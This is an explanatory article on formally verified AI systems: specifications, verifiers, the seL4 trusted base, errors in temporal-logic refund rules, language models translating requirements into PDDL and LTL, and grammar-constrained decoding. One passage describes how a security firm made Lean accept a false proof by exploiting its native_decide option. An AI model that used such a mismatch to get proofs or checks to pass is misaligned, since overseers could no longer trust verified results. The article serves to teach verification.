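# Formally specified AI systems with constrained outputs and reviewable intermediate results

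## What these systems are and how they differ from end-to-end learning

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems follow a formal rule that specifies what they may output, and produce intermediate results that a person or another program can inspect. Engineers use such designs where a wrong output could have serious consequences, as in driving, medicine or the core of an operating system. Some AI safety researchers propose them as a general alternative to end-to-end learning, in which one neural network learns a whole task from examples and nobody prescribes what happens inside it. Ought, a research organisation that favours the structured approach, acknowledged in 2022 that end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and that the structured ones were much worse on standard tests.

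### How end-to-end learning works

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers that encode an input, such as the pixels of a camera image. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable numbers called weights, then passes the results on. The last layer produces numbers that encode an output, such as a steering angle. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

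To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a formula that expresses the gap between actual and desired output as a single number, such as the squared difference between the network's steering angle and a human driver's. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which lists how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many examples.

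Suppose the network has three stages, so that an input x becomes h₁, then h₂, then the output y. The gradient for a weight w₁ in the first stage is a product:

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h₂ · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂w₁

The loss L depends on y alone. No factor in the product specifies what h₁ or h₂ should mean, so training can give them any values that improve the final output. End-to-end learning applies this procedure to a whole task. It trains one model from raw input to final output on the quality of that output, with no prescribed intermediate steps. Glasmachers (2017) explains in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that every module must be differentiable so that gradients can flow through all of them.

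In end-to-end learning, every training step serves the final goal, and nobody has to invent a target for the middle of the network that might be wrong. However, Glasmachers points out that when an engineer sets aside one module for vision and another for planning, nothing forces either module to learn its intended role, and checking whether it has is hard. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has a component named the dynamics network, which looks like a model of how one position leads to the next. Ought notes that this component need not contain anything a person could read as a position, because training tunes all of MuZero's components together for reward.

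### Two commitments that can come apart

The alternative to end-to-end learning has two requirements. The system's outputs must stay within an exactly defined set, and the system must produce at least one intermediate result, between input and output, that a person or program can inspect. A design can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

A hospital uses a neural network to recommend painkiller doses in milligrams from patients' records. The hospital adds a line of code that changes any output above 10 to 10 and any output below 0 to 0. The system can no longer recommend more than 10 milligrams, whatever the record contains. But the doctors still cannot tell why the network recommended 8 milligrams rather than 2, and 8 may be wrong for their patient.

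Now suppose the hospital deletes that line and splits the network in two. The first half estimates the patient's kidney function and displays the estimate, and the second half uses it to compute a dose. A doctor can check the estimate against a laboratory result and catch an error before the patient takes the drug, but nothing prevents the second half from recommending 500 milligrams.

Real systems show the same separation. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, observe that some planning programs provably find the best plan, though their search is too complex for people to follow. They also describe a readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. It adds up 56 components, each of which a doctor can view as a graph. One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered the risk, which no physician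 would believe. The model probably learned this because asthma patients typically received fast and aggressive treatment. Although it was highly accurate on test data, it would have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated asthmatic. Doctors could see the error and set the asthma term to zero, but no theorem had ruled it out beforehand.

### Specifications, verifiers and the trusted base

The hospital's 10-milligram rule is a specification: a statement, in a language with exact meaning, of which outputs or behaviours are acceptable. A more careful hospital would tie the limit to body weight. If w(x) is the weight in kilograms in record x, and d(x) is the recommended dose in milligrams, it could require that

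for every record x, 0 ≤ d(x) ≤ 0.1 · w(x).

A verifier is a program that checks whether an output, plan or proof satisfies a specification. The simplest verifier here would compare each dose with the limit as the dose is produced. A more ambitious verifier would examine the recommending program before anyone used it and prove that the dose stays within the limit for all records. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier of this second kind, which takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools also attach a proof to a "yes".

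A proof of correctness covers only the property stated in the specification. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function named "inc", for increment, that subtracts one from its input. The function is provably correct if its specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

The answer also depends on things outside the program. Suppose a clerk enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, as 154. The limit rises from 7 milligrams to 15.4, and a 15-milligram dose passes the check. The verifier worked correctly, but its guarantee that every output satisfies the specification holds only if its assumptions are true, and the assumption that the weight was in kilograms was false. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Here it consists of the weight in the record, the inequality, the checking program and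 the computer that runs it.

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), gives an unusually full account of what their proof takes for granted. The proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. It assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that any device able to write to memory without going through the processor behaves correctly. The proof used to depend on the compiler, which turns C into machine code, but on some processors another tool now checks the compiler's output, which removes that assumption. The developers also assume that their proof-checking software handled this proof correctly, and they advise anyone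 with doubts to worry about the hardware and the assembly code first.

Experience supports that advice. The seL4 developers report that more than 15 years of use have revealed no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, but small ones in every class of unverified code in the kernel. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a similar result from an outsider's attempt to break a file-compression program. AI agents wrote the program in Lean, a programming language that can also express and check proofs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In 105 million runs on inputs designed to break the program, the verified code showed no memory errors. One serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on, and another was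 in a file-reading module that nobody had proved anything about.

A proof's author can also enlarge the trusted base almost without noticing. Lean checks proofs with a small core program, the kernel, and Lean's developers (2026) point to several independent versions of it that guard against a mistake in any one. But an option called native_decide lets an author settle a question by running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The security company Trail of Bits exploited this option in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), using a mismatch between Lean's logical definitions and its compiled code. For one unusual request to cut a piece out of a text, the logical definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean accepted a few lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.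 The kernel had worked correctly, and a standard command that lists a proof's axioms revealed the extra assumption.

### Ten thousand clean tests and a proof

Most software earns trust through testing. Suppose the hospital's network, without any limit on its output, has handled 10,000 test records and never recommended a dangerous dose. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

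(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003.

So the tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 300 dangerous doses in a million recommendations. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Drug-safety specialists call this shortcut the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

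Even this bound holds only if the records are independent and represent the cases of interest. Ten thousand near-copies of one record are not 10,000 independent trials, and results from an adult ward are little evidence about children. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out such conditions for safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. She finds that existing test sets can be large enough for common harms. Requiring 299 clean results keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, and one widely used test set has 520 prompts. But for any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than one half as high.

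When failures must be very rare, testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system is reliable enough. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises a RAND Corporation calculation, which follows the rule of three, that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail on a ten-hour mission with a probability of one in a billion. Testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

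Unlike testing, a proof shows that code always meets its specification if the assumptions hold, even on records that no tester thought of or that an attacker made up. The line that caps the dose at 10 milligrams needs no test records, because it replaces any higher number the network produces. But the proof gives no failure rate for cases where an assumption is false, and it cannot show that the hospital chose the wrong limit. The seL4 developers therefore still run hundreds of tests on every change to their code. Some test the parts that the proof assumes are correct, and others check that the specification describes what the developers wanted.

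### Where the idea comes from

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea of proving programs correct to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. According to *A Compiler's Story*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, most computer scientists considered the goal unrealistic for the next four decades. In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (2005), Hoare called for an international effort to build, within fifteen years, a compiler that would check the correctness of the programs it translates. The seL4 team completed its main proof in 2009.

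Machine learning makes formal verification harder. In a research programme first published in July 2016, Seshia and colleagues identified problems with all three of the verifier's inputs: the model of the environment, the model of the system, and the specification. Nobody can list everything that may happen around a car in rush-hour traffic. A trained network is far harder to model than a C program, and it may change as new data arrive. It is also unclear how to specify a component that tells humans from other objects, so the researchers suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead.

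Interest in reviewable steps is more recent and less mathematical. In 2022 Ought described a spectrum from outcome-based systems, which are trained on their final results, to process-based systems, which people trust because each step makes sense. Engineers trusted a space telescope's deployment plan in the same way, since nobody could rehearse it in space. A question-answering system at the outcome end is a single network that maps questions to answers. One at the process end uses separate networks to write search queries, extract passages and summarise them, and each network learns from human examples of its own step. OpenAI's WebGPT falls between the two because it keeps the steps but learns whatever queries lead to highly rated answers.

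### Mixed designs and their parts

Ought expected most systems to end up in between, and self-driving cars suggest that it was right. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that is trained end to end but also produces explicit lists of objects and road features. A separate layer checks every path the model proposes. That layer tests the path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but it is partly learned, so its verdicts are not proofs in the seL4 sense. A Waymo vice president told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Its rival Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, but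 Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two companies is greatly exaggerated.

Designers assemble such mixtures from a fairly small stock of parts:

- specifications, on which every formal guarantee depends
- output constraints, which prevent a system from emitting anything outside a specified set, such as text that breaks a grammar
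- shields, which block or replace an agent's actions when these could lead to a violation of the specification
- machine-checked proofs that accompany a program or an answer
- world models, mathematical descriptions of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, which are central to a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI
- concept bottlenecks, layers of human-named concepts through which a network's prediction must pass
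- process supervision, which trains a system on judgements of each reasoning step
- modular pipelines, in which separate components hand readable results to one another.

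## Writing a specification that means what people intend

A verifier's result is only as useful as the specification it checks against. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as calls to other software. They concluded that specification is the bottleneck, because a verifier working from a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan.

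### The main specification languages

Suppose a shop uses such an agent to answer customers and pay refunds. Its programmers could write rules for the agent in several formal languages:

- Types restrict what kind of value may appear in a given place. A refund amount might have to be a whole number of cents, never a piece of text.
- Preconditions and postconditions state what must hold before a piece of code runs and what must hold afterwards. The payment function might require a paid order and guarantee that the shop's balance falls by exactly the refunded amount.
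- Planning languages describe each available action by its preconditions and effects, together with a starting situation and a goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The standard language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).
- Temporal logic describes the order of events. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G x means that x holds at every step, F x that x holds at some step, and x U y that x holds until y does.

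LTL formulas traditionally describe infinite sequences of steps, which suits systems that never stop. A customer conversation ends, so Dantas and colleagues judge an agent's plan using LTLf, a variant that applies the same operators to a finite trace, a record of steps with an end.

### A refund rule with the wrong meaning

The shop's manager asks for a simple rule: no refund before identity is confirmed. Let r stand for "the agent pays a refund at this step" and c for "the shop's system confirms the customer's identity at this step". Since the agent must not pay until confirmation, a programmer might write

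¬r U c

where ¬ means "not". The operator U is known as strong until. As Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Little Tricky Logic*, x U y requires that y eventually holds and that x holds up to that point. So the formula includes something the manager never asked for, which is that every conversation must reach a confirmed identity. Weak until, written W, drops that requirement:

¬r W c = (¬r U c) ∨ G ¬r

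The symbol ∨ means "or". Either confirmation comes and no refund precedes it, or the agent never pays a refund at all.

Suppose a conversation has three steps, in which the customer asks for a refund, the agent asks for proof of identity, and the customer leaves. Both r and c are false at every step. The formula ¬r U c requires c to be true at some step, so it is false and a checker reports a violation. In the weak version, the left half is also false, but G ¬r is true because r is false at every step. The whole formula is therefore true, and the checker reports no violation.

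| Conversation | ¬r U c | ¬r W c |
|---|---|---|
| Request, identity confirmed, refund | true | true |
| Request, refund, identity confirmed | false | false |
| Request, proof of identity requested, customer leaves | false | true |

A programmer who tried only the first two conversations would see no difference between the formulas. If software enforced the strong version, the agent would break the rule by letting an unidentified customer leave.

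Experts make mistakes of this kind too. Greenman and colleagues began their research after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out. Over two years, they surveyed students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. People made errors when reading formulas, writing them and judging whether a trace satisfied one. They made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is the step that produces a specification.

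### How well language models translate requirements

Few people can write temporal logic or PDDL, so many researchers want language models to write it for them. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL were semantically correct, meaning that they described the intended task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, also cites the lower figure.

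*Planetarium* (2024), by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, tested language models on small planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks with a robot arm or carrying balls between rooms. Each model received a description in English and a PDDL file that defined the possible actions, and had to write the starting situation and the goal. GPT-4o, which saw no worked examples, scored 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers trained further on the benchmark's practice problems, scored 34.2%.

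To grade an answer, a program turned it and the reference solution into graphs of objects and facts. It added any facts that the goal implied, then checked whether the objects could be matched so that the two graphs were identical. Most of GPT-4o's answers failed this test, although 96.1% were grammatical PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. When an answer was solvable but incorrect, the planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. Many of the errors came from models attaching types to objects in puzzles whose definitions had none, probably because they had seen typed versions in training.

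Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, drew 60 problems from the same three puzzle families and let each model revise its answer up to twice after automatic feedback. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper model, ended at 27% without a worked example and 42% with one. GPT-5.5 reached 93% and 98%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% in both conditions. The revisions explain little of the newer models' high scores, since both were already above 93% on their first attempts. The older model's low scores suggest that the sample was not unusually easy.

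The range in the survey describes 2024 models on three puzzles, so it is a poor guide to what models could do in 2026. It also does not measure how well models write safety rules. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium assumes the definition of the possible actions already exists, whereas people working on a real project may have to write that too. It is also unclear how well models handle harder planning tasks. When Rosa and colleagues moved to a version of PDDL with durations, numerical quantities and an objective to minimise, 93% to 100% of the two newer models' answers passed all the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. Some of the mismatches may be correct answers in a different form, so the true accuracy lies somewhere between the two rates.

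Temporal logic, the natural choice for expressing the refund rule, is harder for models. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. Accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 63% (GPT-5 mini) to 83% (GPT-5.2).

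In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting with formulas. They generated 897 distinct formulas at random, added rewritten versions of many of them, and produced English descriptions for the models to translate back. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula in 68% of cases without examples and 69% with them, and GPT-5.5 in 63% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and their temporal operators more deeply nested. Few shops would want a rule as complicated as the worst of these, so the scores probably understate performance on ordinary requirements. Some errors also came from the English descriptions, which other language models had paraphrased. People had to rewrite 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

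In these experiments the models could mostly choose their own symbols or use placeholders, but in practice a formula must use the names that the software records. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested this with older models and found that GPT-4o produced a correct formula 8.3% of the time when given no examples. GPT-4o's main failure was using names that did not match the supplied list or did not exist.

### Empty, incomplete and over-strict rules

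The strong-until rule is too strict because it treats acceptable behaviour as a violation. People tend to notice this kind of error because the checker keeps flagging conversations that look fine. Rules that are too weak are harder to notice because the checker reports no problem.

A rule is vacuous if it is true without constraining anything. Suppose the programmer writes a formula about an event called "refund_paid", but the shop's software records the event as "refund_issued". The formula's r is then false at every step of every conversation, so the weak-until rule is true even when the agent pays a stranger. The naming errors in *NeuroNL2LTL* matter because they can make a rule vacuous in this way.

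Newcomb and Ochoa found a related mistake in the translation of a requirement that the models got right on only 17% of attempts. The requirement allowed operators to override an automatic system manually except under two special conditions. GPT-5 mini wrote, in effect, "if the automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, then an override is permitted". An "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Under either special condition the first part is false, so the formula is true even if the system permits an override, which the requirement was meant to prevent. Similarly, the rule "if identity is confirmed, the agent may pay" does not forbid the refund agent from paying when identity is not confirmed.

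The most common error in their data was omission, which they recorded 32 times. One requirement stated that only the person who started a call could talk and that everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered only the speaker or only the listeners. The weak-until refund rule is also incomplete. Once the shop has confirmed an identity, the rule permits any number of refunds of any size to any account. An agent that never pays anybody also satisfies the rule. To rule out that agent, the shop would need to add a formula requiring that every valid request eventually leads to a payment.

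### Checks on the specification itself

Some mistakes can be found by computation. Bayat and colleagues used a program called Spot to discard random formulas that no trace could satisfy, along with trivial ones. The same program can decide whether two formulas agree on every trace, which helps when a model or a programmer has produced two candidate rules. For the refund rule, the disagreement is easy to work out by hand. The weak version is true and the strong version false when the agent never pays and identity confirmation never comes:

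(¬r W c) ∧ ¬(¬r U c) = G(¬r ∧ ¬c)

Here ∧ means "and". The shortest counterexample is a conversation in which neither event happens. The manager can settle the matter without reading either formula, by saying whether a customer who leaves without identification or a refund has broken the rule.

Comparing candidates does not expose a mistake that both contain, such as the wrong event name, but mutation can. The programmer takes a real record of an acceptable conversation and damages it, for example by deleting the confirmation before a refund. If the checker still reports no violation, the rule does not constrain what it should. The programmer can also mutate the rule, replacing W with U, and run both versions on the shop's collection of test conversations. If every verdict stays the same, the collection cannot distinguish the two rules and needs another example. However, mutation depends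 on somebody thinking of the right kind of damage, and it cannot show that the shop has forgotten a rule altogether.

Another check translates the formula back into plain language for a person to approve. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical templates, so that the wording follows the formula exactly, and their system builds nothing until the user confirms the sentence. A language model adds an explanation, but the user's approval applies only to the template's wording. This check should catch a missing clause or a reversed condition, but it would probably miss the error in the refund rule. The template renders x U y as "x holds until y holds", and a manager who read "no refund until identity is confirmed" would approve it, because the English still has the ambiguity that misled the programmer. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest adding a diagram that shows a formula along a timeline.

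All of these methods end with a human judgement, and *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gives reason to doubt its reliability. In the study, 62 people saw a simple game of capture the flag and a set of temporal-logic constraints on one team's movements. For each of 30 cases, they decided whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet them. They were right 45% of the time on average. They leaned towards approval, doing well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed a loss. Presenting the constraints as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but were also especially prone to overconfidence.

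Working out all the consequences of several constraints is harder than reading one refund rule, so 45% is not an estimate of how often a manager would misjudge her rule. The task is closer to approving specifications for verified software, where many conditions interact. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for humans to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

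A second language model cannot yet replace the human reader. Rosa and colleagues included a model to critique each PDDL translation and compared its verdicts with their own on 24 outputs. Its verdicts matched theirs on 13. It accepted 3 translations that misrepresented the task and rejected 8 faithful ones.

### Harms that resist formal statement

Even a perfect translator needs a definition to work from, and critics of formal methods can fairly object that the harms people fear most from advanced AI, such as deception and manipulation, have no agreed definition in terms of recorded events. Whether the refund agent deceived a customer depends on what the customer came to believe and whether the agent's words were likely to mislead, and a log of messages and payments records neither. Checking whether the agent's statements were true isn't enough, because the agent can deceive a customer by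 leaving out something important or say something false by mistake.

A translator may also produce a neat formula for an aim that the available definitions cannot express. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from colleagues, most of whom had never used PDDL. They balanced the set so that half the goals could not be expressed with the available definitions. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones, although the instructions explicitly allowed it to decline. Such answers were frequent with an earlier version of the instructions, which gave no examples of why a goal might be inexpressible.

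One reply, from Seshia and colleagues, is to specify the whole car instead of the component that recognises objects. They concede that a learned component may be impossible to specify, for instance when its task resembles imitating a human. Requiring a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object is much easier, and this rule does not mention the recognition component. They would accept an approximate specification of that component, inferred from its behaviour, as an aid to testing. They also suggest replacing some yes-or-no rules with quantitative ones, which fit better with the numerical scores used in machine learning.

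This works well when the harm is a physical or recorded event. The refund rule, for example, limits what the agent can do with the shop's money without defining honesty or good judgement. Even if a fraudster convinces the agent of a false story, it cannot pay him before the shop confirms his identity. Li and colleagues likewise find that small, stable limits, such as speed limits and boundaries on where a robot may go, are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction.

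But the argument still depends on the difficult component. The car must measure its distance from objects with sensors, and if its vision system fails to detect a cyclist, the recorded distance may satisfy the rule just before a collision. The learned component has moved from the specification into the trusted base. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that the distance rule assumes the car has sensors to check it.

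The reply is weakest when the harm is done through words. The shop can require that any price the agent quotes match its database, and that the agent show the refund policy before a customer gives up a claim. These rules prevent particular lies and omissions, but an agent could still quote every price correctly and talk an anxious customer out of a refund she was owed. To cover that case, developers can write principles in ordinary language and train a model to follow them, as in Constitutional AI. But Dantas and colleagues point out that the principles may conflict, and that nobody can prove the model complies with any of them.

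## Restricting a language model's output to a grammar

Rules about the form of a text avoid many of these difficulties, because a program can check them from the characters alone. For example, when the shop's refund agent orders a payment, the payment software might accept only JSON messages like {"cents": 450}. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange named values. A schema specifies the fields a JSON message must have and the type of each value. More generally, a grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings of characters are valid. Constrained decoding is an output constraint that enforces such rules while a language model writes.

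### How masking works

A language model generates one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few symbols. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software chooses a token.

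The software first turns the schema into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as text arrives. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows an automaton for JSON messages with one whole-number field, the form of the payment message. In the starting state, only an opening brace may come next. A digit must follow the field name and colon. After a digit, the text may continue with another digit or a closing brace, and it must end after the closing brace. Because an automaton has a fixed number of states, it cannot keep count of brackets that may be nested to unlimited depth. For programming languages and other nested text, the software uses a parser, which keeps a record of the brackets still open.

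Tokens do not line up neatly with the symbols of a grammar. As Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) explain in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, one token may contain several symbols or only a fragment of one. A single token might hold the last digit of the refund and the closing brace. The software therefore has to work out, for every token in the vocabulary, whether adding all its characters would leave a text that can still become valid. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) states the condition exactly. If x is the text so far and L is the set of valid strings, then

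allowed(x) = {v : there is some text y such that xvy is in L}.

Every other token gets probability zero, which is called masking. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to one. If p(v | x) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Z(x) if v is allowed, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(x) is the sum of p over the allowed tokens. Say the agent has written {"cents": 45 and the model gives probability 0.6 to "0", 0.1 to "}" and 0.3 to " euros". The mask removes " euros", so Z is 0.7, and the other two tokens rise to about 0.86 and 0.14.

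Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023) described this procedure, using a parser that lists the allowed tokens, in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*. They could not use it with OpenAI's models because the company did not reveal the probabilities. Providers now run it on their own servers, and it adds little time. Chavan (2026) tested five small models in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* and found that the tool XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and typically slowed generation by less than 4%. An older tool, Outlines, took seconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by 9% to 13%.

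Masking does not guarantee that the output is complete. Dang and colleagues point out that a model may keep opening braces, each one allowed, until it reaches its length limit without closing any. Their version also masks tokens that would leave too little room to finish. Diffusion language models have another problem because they fill in several positions at once. If only decimal numbers are valid, "1." and ".1" are both acceptable, but a model that chooses each position separately may produce "..". Dang and Ermon (2026) solve this in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* by sampling whole sequences that the automaton accepts. On a test of calls to other software, their method raised one model's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5%.

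### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask removes only tokens that cannot lead to a valid string. It does not account for how likely the model is to produce a valid string after each remaining token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the model continues validly with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid string, so the mask removes neither, and the software still picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask forces a continuation to which the model gave a probability of only 1%.

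A more faithful method would let the model write freely and keep only the valid outputs. This produces the model's true distribution conditional on validity:

p(y | valid) = p(y) / P(valid) for a valid string y, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the model writes A and continues validly with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. For B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total probability of a valid output is 0.099, so B's probability given a valid output is 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%, but masking gives it only 10%.

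The distortion can also inflate the probability of a single rare string. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers a model that gives equal probability to every string of five binary digits, and a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17. Under masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros, so 00000 gets probability 1/2.

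Throwing away invalid outputs would take about ten attempts per valid answer in the A-and-B example, and the number can be impractically large for a complicated grammar. A correction that takes less computation tracks how much probability the mask removed and weights the outputs accordingly. Out of 1,000 masked outputs, about 900 start with A and 100 with B. Giving each A output a weight of 0.01 and each B output a weight of 0.9 produces totals of 9 and 90, which restores B's 91% share. Dang and colleagues apply such weights while the model is still writing, and use a simpler statistical model to predict which partial outputs are likely to become valid ones. These methods still require several candidates for each answer.

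### Whether the request or the mask does the damage

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that language models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Many researchers blamed the distortion caused by masking and tried to correct the decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether masking was responsible by giving six open-weight models mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered freely, with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, or with the same prompt and a mask.

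Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect appeared even without a mask. The models tended to write less when they had to use a format, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, which suggests that the format request disrupts the reasoning that models write out before answering.

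The request did not lower the average scores of three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. But enforcing a format with a mask could still lower scores sharply. On the mathematics problems, asking GPT-5.4 nano for XML lowered its score by less than 3 points, while enforcing XML lowered it by 59. The model filled the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of a solution. Enforcing JSON did no harm, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output had concentrated on JSON.

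Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the main source of the accuracy loss. On 200 school mathematics problems, the effect of asking three open-weight models for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Applying the mask then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. With so few models and only one task, these results do not overturn the averages in *The Format Tax*, but they show that an average poorly predicts the effect on any particular model.

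A mask appears at first to make very small models less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights on 1,000 simple problems each. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7% contained the right answer. With a mask, all outputs fitted the schema, but only 11.0% contained the right answer.

However, the 19.7% includes correct answers inside broken JSON, which a program could not have used. If only usable answers count, accuracy was 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. The experiment therefore shows a large loss from the mask or almost none, depending on whether correct answers in broken JSON count. Lee and colleagues count them because they want to measure reasoning separately from formatting. A company whose software rejects broken JSON would care more about how many answers are both correct and usable.

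### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, count only usable answers, and they prove that on this measure a mask cannot reduce expected accuracy. Let Y* be the correct answer, written as a sequence of T tokens. At each step, masking divides the probability of the correct token by Z, the share of probability on allowed tokens. The probability of the whole answer becomes

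q(Y*) = p(Y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

No Z exceeds 1, so q(Y*) is at least as large as p(Y*). If the mask removes any token that had positive probability along the way, q(Y*) is strictly larger. The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.
- The correct answer is valid under the grammar.
- An answer that does not fit the grammar counts as wrong.

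The A-and-B example shows how little this guarantees. Suppose each first token begins exactly one valid string, and the correct answer is the one that starts with B.

| Outcome | No mask | Mask | True conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct (B) | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| Valid but wrong (A) | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| Invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

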